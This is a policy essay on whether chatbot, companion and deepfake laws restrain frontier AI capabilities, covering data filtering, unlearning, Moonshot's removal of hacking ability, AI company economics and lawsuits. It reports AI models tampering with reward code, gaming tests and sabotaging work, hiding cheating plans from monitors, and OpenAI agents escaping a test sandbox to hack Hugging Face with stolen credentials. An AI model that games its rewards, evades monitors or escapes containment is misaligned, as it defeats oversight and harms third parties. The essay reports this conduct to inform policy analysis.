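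The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They also gave the models up to 10,000 steps of *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of data, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The models remained resistant to relearning it. By comparison, people can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

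This is good evidence that a harmful ability can be removed without weakening the rest, but it has two limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, so an attacker could paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine. The experiment also tested only factual knowledge, in small models that were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of the training documents, and they don't expect it to work for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick, possibly because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to refuse it.

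In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. It worked better in larger models. For the largest ones, a filtered model would need 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same medical ability as an unfiltered one. If this trend continues in frontier models, developers will be able to remove more kinds of harmful knowledge without weakening other abilities, and they will have less reason to fear a law that requires it.

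Filtering sexual images out of an image model's training data can also affect how it draws people. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after using an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. Users complained that the model drew people badly. The company explained that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the data, and a few weeks later it released version 2.1 with a much looser filter. OpenAI found a subtler side effect when it filtered sexual and violent images for DALL-E 2. The filter reduced how often the word "woman" appeared in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%, so the model drew fewer women. OpenAI corrected this by reweighting the remaining images during training.

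In both cases, the filter weakened abilities closely related to the material it removed. A model trained on less nudity was worse at depicting human bodies, but neither company had to give up anything like reasoning or coding ability.

### Unlearning and blocking

A developer can try to suppress an ability in a trained model through further training, called *unlearning*. One technique, circuit breaking, uses sets of harmful and harmless texts. The training keeps the model's internal activity on harmless texts close to what it was before, but pushes its activity on harmful texts in an unrelated direction so that the model can no longer produce a useful continuation of them.

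The immediate side effects of unlearning can be small. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a related technique to reduce a model's score on hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

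Unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no weapons biology, and the protection quickly failed. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same treatment. This may not matter much for a company that keeps its parameters private, because customers usually can't retrain the model as they please. But for an open-weight model, unlearning that satisfies a law on the day of release could be undone within a week.

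Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Using both methods gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

Blocking a model's harmful output leaves the underlying ability intact. In a typical system, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It reduced the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

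A legislator can read those last two figures as the price of compliance, which is far below the cost of a second pretraining run.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case than biology because it is a skill and overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to reduce hacking ability in an open-weight model close to the frontier.

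The earlier model, Kimi K3, was not exceptional at hacking. It scored 32.2% in a British and American government evaluation, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In AISI's earlier 32-step network test, it completed an average of 17 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

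Moonshot then gave the model much more post-training across hundreds of kinds of task, as the company explains in its launch post on the Kimi website. This produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability rose steadily during the training, though nobody had set out to teach it to attack anything. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

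The company measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
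|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without filtering, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the released model still scores 47.7 points higher than K3.

That fraction may understate the effect, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Statisticians often handle such ceilings by using the logarithm of the odds of success, and on that scale filtering undid about 27% of the improvement. Most of the improvement remained on either measure.

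The experiment compared two versions of one large model, one trained with security material and one without, so we can attribute the 9.5 points to that material with some confidence. The result suggests that most of K3.1 Pro's gain came from getting better at programming and working through long tasks, which fits AISI's view that hacking ability is largely a by-product.

The K3.1 Pro case doesn't show that hacking and coding are inseparable, because the model started from K3, which had presumably learned a good deal about security during pretraining. The biology experiment filtered the data from the beginning, and a developer that did the same for hacking might get a larger reduction. We also can't tell from K3.1 Pro's coding scores whether the filtering weakened its coding. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3, but the extra training could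 have hidden a small loss. The test scores also don't measure how much it would cost someone to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the published parameters on security exercises.

No law against a specific harm caused the removal. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and argued that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) notes that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. The proposal may have encouraged the company, but Moonshot must have planned the training well before then.

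Moonshot could fully comply with a law that required developers to remove cyberattack material from their training data and still publish a model that solves 81% of the tasks. If the law instead set a cap on the score, say at K3's 33.3%, the company could try filtering from the start of pretraining. If that failed, it would have to give up some coding ability or keep the parameters private. Only a cap well below the score that filtering can achieve would restrain general capability, and it would do so by making the model worse at the work most customers pay for.

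### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Changing what a model knows about one subject often has little effect on the rest of what it can do, but training it to behave badly in one respect can change how it behaves in general. Training it to behave well in one respect might likewise improve its general behavior. If so, a chatbot law might make models more trustworthy without making them any less capable.

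The best-known evidence comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It gave disturbing answers to a selected set of these questions about 20% of the time. These included proposals that AI should enslave humanity and dangerous suggestions for a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no disturbing answers to the same questions.

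In one control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't produce the broad change. This suggests that the model trained on the original examples had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

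*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, later supported this explanation. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to different characters, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the bad training. They also reversed the damage by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples. That is encouraging, but they were restoring a model that had been deliberately damaged. A law needs good training to improve a model that already behaves fairly normally, which is harder.

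Flattery is closer to what the chatbot laws cover. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. The first rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, though they had never trained it to do so. A comparison model not trained on the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

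The researchers then trained the model to stop flattering users and cheating on the easier tasks. Tampering became less common but didn't disappear. This is direct evidence that reducing flattery can also reduce more serious dishonesty, but the starting rate of tampering was only about 0.14%, in a setting the researchers had designed to tempt the model.

A later experiment shows where such transfer can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on real exercises that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. After standard safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.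 More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

This result matters a great deal for chatbot laws because the repair succeeded in the conversations those laws give companies a reason to improve, but failed in the dangerous settings.

Comparisons across existing models also give little sign that a model that behaves well in one respect will behave well in others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, while tests of the same aspect of safety often don't. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks for agents, found a median correlation of 0.22 between them, and concluded that the data don't support a single underlying safety factor.

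*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measure three separate factors. One was strictness in refusing requests, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness had almost no correlation (0.01) with a second factor, which was based partly on a test of truthfulness. So if lawsuits and fines make developers train their models to refuse more, we shouldn't expect the models to become more honest.

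### Whether chatbot laws could improve alignment

A chatbot law could still make models more trustworthy in general but, among other things, the developer would have to comply by training the model rather than by adding standing instructions or a classifier, which would be cheaper. Duties on flattery and emotional dependence are the most likely to require training, because a filter can recognise a sexual image more easily than a reply that is slightly too agreeable.

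Whether the training improves the model's behaviour in other settings would also depend on what it teaches. A developer might reward the model for telling people unwelcome truths, which could plausibly carry over to telling an engineer that an experiment has failed. Or the developer might only train the model to avoid certain phrases with users who seem young. Both could satisfy a regulator who tests the product by posing as a teenager, but the second gives no reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere.

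Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting and sometimes planned to cheat. When they penalised it for writing down such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning them, and the researchers lost a useful warning sign. A law that judged chatbots by visible signs of manipulation could create a similar incentive if developers trained directly against the regulator's test.

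Finally, the improvement would have to carry over to the model's work as an agent. The Anthropic experiment suggests this won't happen reliably unless training includes agent tasks, and the companion laws give developers no reason to include them.

Even if all this worked, the law would not slow the growth of capability and might speed it up, since a company can let an honest agent work alone for longer and do more of the company's research. That could still be a good tradeoff for someone whose main worry is a model that deceives its developers.

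Legislators could, with little added burden, make it more likely that a fix for one kind of task also works in others. A law on flattery or deception could require large developers to report the results of the same honesty tests before and after they change a model, both in ordinary conversations and in long coding tasks. Developers would then have some reason to fix the model as a whole, and outsiders could see whether a change made for conversations also improved honesty in coding tasks.

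## Whether lost revenue slows general AI development or redirects it

A law that took away enough of the money that pays for training could slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, even if it didn't change any model. Suppose a legislature bans AI companions for minors. A developer loses customers, its investors expect less revenue, and it has less to spend on its next general model.

However, the developer can now move the engineers who worked on the companion, and the chips that ran it, to other work, which may be more dangerous than a chatbot for teenagers.

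### Estimating the loss and the gain

We can estimate the loss by multiplying three numbers:

Fall in investment = share of revenue × fraction removed × responsiveness

The share is the proportion of a developer's expected revenue that comes from the regulated use. The fraction is the proportion of the revenue from that use that the law eliminates. Responsiveness is the percentage by which investment in general models falls when expected revenue falls by 1%.

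Suppose, for illustration, that AI companions bring in 2% of revenue, the law removes half of that, and investment falls by the same percentage as total revenue. Investment then falls by 1%. If progress is also proportional to investment, a year's progress takes 365 / 0.99 = 368.7 days, so it arrives less than four days late. At the rate METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model that would have had a time horizon of 27 hours would have one of about 26.4 hours.

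Now suppose the companion used 3% of the company's computing power, and half of that, or 1.5% of the total, moves to training general models. Since general training uses only part of the total, the computing power for that training grows by at least 1.5%, which outweighs the 1% loss. The table adds two variations.

| Assumptions | Loss | Gain | A year's progress arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% share, half removed, nothing moves | 1% | 0% | 3.7 days late |
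| The same, but computing power moves | 1% | 1.5% | 1.8 days early |
| The same, but responsiveness is 3 because investors take fright | 3% | 1.5% | 5.6 days late |
| The law requires only reminders, which drive away 2% of the regulated revenue | 0.04% | 0% | 3.5 hours late |

The last row is closest to most companion laws in force, because they let the product stay on the market.

The formula also uses revenue where profit would often be more accurate. If a product costs more to run than it earns, a law that removes it leaves the developer with more money for everything else.

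### How much revenue is at stake

A 2% share is probably too high for companions. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Appetizer Mobile (2025) reports that the analytics firm Appfigures counted $82 million for the first half of 2025, but Appfigures used a narrower definition, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

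OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic took in about $16.9 billion in the same quarter, judging by the half-year and nine-month totals in Yang's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026). Even if the total revenue of companion apps had doubled since the first quarter, it would have been only about 1% of these two companies' combined revenue. Most companion revenue also goes to smaller firms, and a frontier developer gets some of it only if an app pays to use its model.

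General assistants could raise the share, since laws such as SB 243 probably cover ChatGPT. Yang reports that consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue, so minors would have to provide 4% of consumer revenue to account for 2% of the total. That seems possible, but many teenagers use the free version, and a law that only requires age checks and parental controls would not drive most of them away. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Generative AI apps on track to surpass $10B in consumer spending* cites a forecast by the analytics firm Sensor Tower for all generative AI apps, including productivity tools. At $600 million a year, companion apps would account for about 6% of that spending.

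For image and video generators, the fraction of sales that a law removes matters more than the share of the developer's revenue that comes from these tools. A company can comply with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes by blocking certain requests while it keeps selling its generator. If image and video tools brought in 10% of a developer's revenue, and filters drove away one in fifty of those tools' customers, the company would lose about 0.2% of its total revenue.

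How much a developer cuts spending when it loses revenue is harder to estimate. Statsenko (2026) reports in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It therefore spent roughly $20.9 billion, less than half of which came from customers. If investors kept supplying the same amount of money, a 1% fall in revenue would reduce spending by only about 0.5%.

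However, investors fund AI companies because they expect revenue later. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. If investors saw a chatbot law as a sign of stricter laws to come, they might cut their funding by more than the lost sales alone would justify.

Ordinary business risk is much larger than these revenue losses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. That shortfall is about twenty times the revenue loss in the illustration.

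### Character.AI's founders and its bankruptcy

Character.AI is the clearest case of talent moving from companion chatbots to general models. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded the company in 2021. In August 2024, Google hired them back in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology (Quartz, 2026). Dozens of other employees went with them, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

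Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. At Google he became one of the leaders of Gemini, the company's main family of models, and in June 2026 he moved to OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the very high value AI companies place on the few people who can direct such research. If a law closed a companion product and freed even one such person, general development could gain far more than the product's share of staff or computing power would suggest.

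No companion law caused this move, since New York had not yet passed the first one. The first lawsuit over a user's death also came after the deal. Character.AI's own explanation, quoted in Willison (2024), was that many more pretrained models had become available, so it planned to make more use of other companies' models and concentrate on post-training and new products.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after its costs had exceeded its revenue for years. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures from the Character.AI chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026, computing and salaries together averaged about $9.5 million a month. Even at peak revenue, the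 company would have lost more than $4 million a month on those two costs alone. Its actual losses were $8–9 million a month.

Legal pressure contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy. In a court filing, the company listed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" alongside its high costs. The families' lawsuits relied on claims such as negligence and product liability, according to Fortune (2026), so this pressure came largely from general law rather than the new chatbot statutes. The company's decision to end open-ended chat for minors may also have reduced its revenue. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Legal pressure probably brought the bankruptcy forward and may have made it harder to find new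 investors.

The bankruptcy had little effect on general AI development because Character.AI had already stopped building its own foundation models and was adapting open-weight ones to save money. Its computing budget, about $7 million a month in 2026, was also only roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's total spending, so another developer would gain almost nothing by renting the same chips.

Character.ai's app may survive the company's bankruptcy. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million and will keep the service running. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a license to some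 of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. A court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

Character.AI's founders wanted to build "personalized superintelligence", and investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The company began withdrawing from pretraining for commercial reasons two years before its bankruptcy, and one of its founders then helped lead a much larger effort at Google. Those facts weaken the case for counting the withdrawal as a success, even for someone who wants fewer companies at the frontier.

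### Sora and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video-generation app, is a better guide to what happens to computing power when a company drops a product. The app launched in September 2025 and reached first place in Apple's App Store. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and stop offering the model to outside developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power when every frontier developer was short of it, and that OpenAI faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google.

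The app also earned only $2.1 million over its lifetime, according to Don't Do It Yourself's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Video App Amid IPO Push* (2026). The investment research firm Sacra estimates in *Why Sora failed* that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on video generation. At that rate, Sora's lifetime revenue would have covered less than three and a half hours of its running costs.

Sacra's estimate of Sora's daily cost may be too high. It assumes that each ten-second clip cost about $1.30, which implies around 11.5 million clips a day, but the app had only about 5 million monthly users. Even if the true cost was a tenth of the estimate, Sora's lifetime revenue would have covered less than a day and a half of operation, so a law that banned Sora would have saved OpenAI money.

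The Sora app's closure is only weakly linked to deepfake rules. iThinkDifferent's *OpenAI kills Sora app as it pivots to enterprise AI* suggests that limits on depicting public figures made the app less appealing. CNN reports that copyright holders also complained soon after the launch. These pressures may have contributed to the fall in monthly downloads from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. But users often lose interest in a novelty, and the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes did not apply until more than eight months after OpenAI announced the closure.

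Child protection had more to do with OpenAI's decision that month to shelve ChatGPT's "adult mode" indefinitely. Chief executive Sam Altman had announced the feature in October 2025, saying it would let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults, and OpenAI had already delayed it twice. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) attributes one delay to failures in age verification that could have exposed millions of minors to explicit content.

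SB 243 was in force in California by then. Erotic text for adults remained legal, but the statute and the lawsuits against chatbot companies probably made mistakes about users' ages look more expensive.

News reports emphasize other causes. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) describes opposition inside and outside the company, and *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* (heise online) relays a report that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive. OpenAI told reporters it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

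So fear of legal liability, perhaps among the investors, may have been one of several reasons. OpenAI gave up whatever the feature might have earned, but the feature had never launched, so there was no large group of chips to reassign.

### The shift to coding agents

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and other work uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The Decoder describes the Sora closure as part of a plan to give more computing power to coding tools and business customers. OpenAI told CNN that Sora's research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, now to advance robotics.

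Business sales then grew much faster than consumer sales. Yang quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that business sales doubled between the second and third quarters, helped by coding and cybersecurity products, while consumer sales rose 20%. If each side now brings in $5 billion a quarter, business customers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. This doesn't prove that Sora's chips caused the faster growth in business sales. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits newer models as well as business products, and OpenAI had also cut its prices.

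Gains in coding tend to bring gains in hacking and help to automate AI research. A chip moved from making videos to improving a coding agent may therefore add more to dangerous capabilities than the company's average chip does.

However, some of the freed chips will serve coding customers rather than train models. Revenue from those customers can pay for training later, but the immediate gain is smaller than if every chip moved to research.

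A legal ban might also work differently from OpenAI's voluntary decision to close Sora, which it made because it had better uses for the chips. If a law closed a company's profitable AI companion, the company would have to move the chips to a use it had considered less profitable. That might be coding or another entertainment product, or the company might rent fewer chips. The assumption that half the computing power moves to general training fits a company that is short of chips, as OpenAI was in March 2026, but half may be much too high for a company that has plenty.

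### Smaller firms and scarce capital

The economic route looks stronger for small firms because many compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If audits, age checks and legal advice cost $2 million a year, that would be about 3% of Character.AI's peak annual revenue, but only 0.004% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

A delayed launch also hurts a small firm more than a large one. A large developer can keep selling its old model while it finishes a child-safety assessment. A startup losing money as fast as Character.AI would lose about $25 million during a three-month delay, roughly the cash the winning bidder offered for the whole app.

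But when a small firm closes for these reasons, little frontier research is usually lost. Most companion startups can adapt another company's model, as Character.AI ended up doing. If a large developer then hires the closed firm's engineers, a law could reduce the number of AI companies and still speed up frontier research.

The more serious possibility is that the largest developers run short of money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, OpenAI needed about $207 billion in new capital through 2030 to meet its computing commitments. The article also projected a $14 billion operating loss for 2026, which now looks low after a loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter.

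If a law cost OpenAI 1% of its present revenue, or $500 million a year, the company would have to raise about $2 billion more over four years, which is about 1% of the $207 billion it already needs to raise. Investors willing to supply the $207 billion would probably supply this too.

A developer that could barely finance a new data center might cancel the whole project after losing a small amount of revenue. A law that caused such a loss would make no difference in most years and a large difference in a few, and nobody could predict which. Averaged over many cases, the effect might still be close to the 1% in the formula, unless investors panicked.

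The effect of lost revenue also depends on whether the developer is short of money or short of chips. Lost sales hurt a developer more when money is short, and it may have to give up chips when it closes a product. If chips are short but investors are generous, the lost sales hardly matter, and the developer can put every chip the law frees to valuable use in other work. A law that directly limits data centers avoids this redirection because it restricts how many chips a developer can run for any purpose.

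## Court precedents, registries and testing powers reused for larger risks

A law that demands almost nothing of developers can still leave a government better equipped for the next problem. Legislators create a register, a reporting duty or an inspection power to address one harm, and officials later use it for another. Judges similarly apply the reasoning of earlier cases to new ones. Reuse saves time because the staff, forms and legal definitions already exist.

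Reusing a legal tool restrains a dangerous capability only if the tool lets someone detect or forbid that capability. A form for reporting how many users saw a crisis message does neither. A court's power to order a company to stop an activity is much more flexible, and in 2026 several American states tried to extend it from chatbots to the training of frontier models.

### Product, speech and foreseeability in the chatbot cases

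Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. Three parts of her ruling could matter for larger risks.

Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about ideas the characters expressed. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Product liability also protects bystanders, so a company whose network was attacked by someone else's AI agent might argue that the agent was a defective product.

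Conway also declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If later courts decide that it is, the First Amendment will make laws restricting chatbot output harder to defend, perhaps including a law against explaining how to make a virus more dangerous.

Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged such a risk.

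The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed if Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in a California state court in August 2025, raises similar claims of defective design and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The misuse argument is partly about foreseeability, since a manufacturer can be responsible for misuse it should have expected.

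Many more families and users have sued since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits in October, on top of a dozen earlier ones. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California's courts have grouped many of the earlier suits into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so one judge could decide the product and speech questions for all of them.

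The chatbot case most relevant to catastrophe concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model helped a terrorist make a weapon would probably offer the same defense. If courts reject that defense in shooting cases, developers will have more reason to find and block dangerous users, which would improve safeguards but not limit the model's capabilities.

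So far these suits have changed products more than models, as with Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI's parental controls.

### States ask courts to limit model development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He accuses them in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of aiding mass shooters, encouraging suicide and collecting children's data. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and Florida wants up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Uthmeier says tens of thousands of Florida's ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million,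 or about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, seeking an order that would limit data collection from children under 13, among other changes (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

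*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28, Uthmeier used the same lawsuit to make a much larger request, for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. As evidence, the state cited a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Florida's lawyers also used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against it, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

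Within four months, a suit over harm to children became a way to limit frontier development, and the state didn't need a new law or a new case.

The judge may not agree to halt model development. Courts usually fit a temporary order to the wrongs alleged in the suit, and a halt would go far beyond claims about a child's data or a misleading advertisement. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

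OpenAI announced after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models, but the filing did not prompt the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ran from September 20 to October 1, starting eight days before Uthmeier filed the motion, and was a response to a research model gaining limited access to the internet.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix note close similarities to the states' earlier cases against Meta, including the claims about engagement and children's data. Those cases ended in a settlement in August. The states also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Some of the demands would restrict work on self-improving models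 unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

On November 12, a group of nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. They include Heat Initiative, which had campaigned against child abuse material online. California sued OpenAI four days later.

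| Suit | Legal basis | What it asks of model development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Since September, no new models without independent safeguards |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Mainly consumer protection | In some demands, no self-improving models unless aligned |
| Nonprofits, November 2026 | Unfair competition law, including a public nuisance theory | No further development of the most advanced models |
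| California, November 2026 | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes to business practices |

### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

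Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. The alleged conduct did not involve a child, an AI companion or a deepfake, and it happened before release, so a statute about what customers see would not cover it.

The suit uses some of the same legal theories as the chatbot cases. Its title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and Florida had also used public nuisance and a law against deceptive trade practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tests its models, much as the eight states say it misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the same kind of argument Garcia made about her son.

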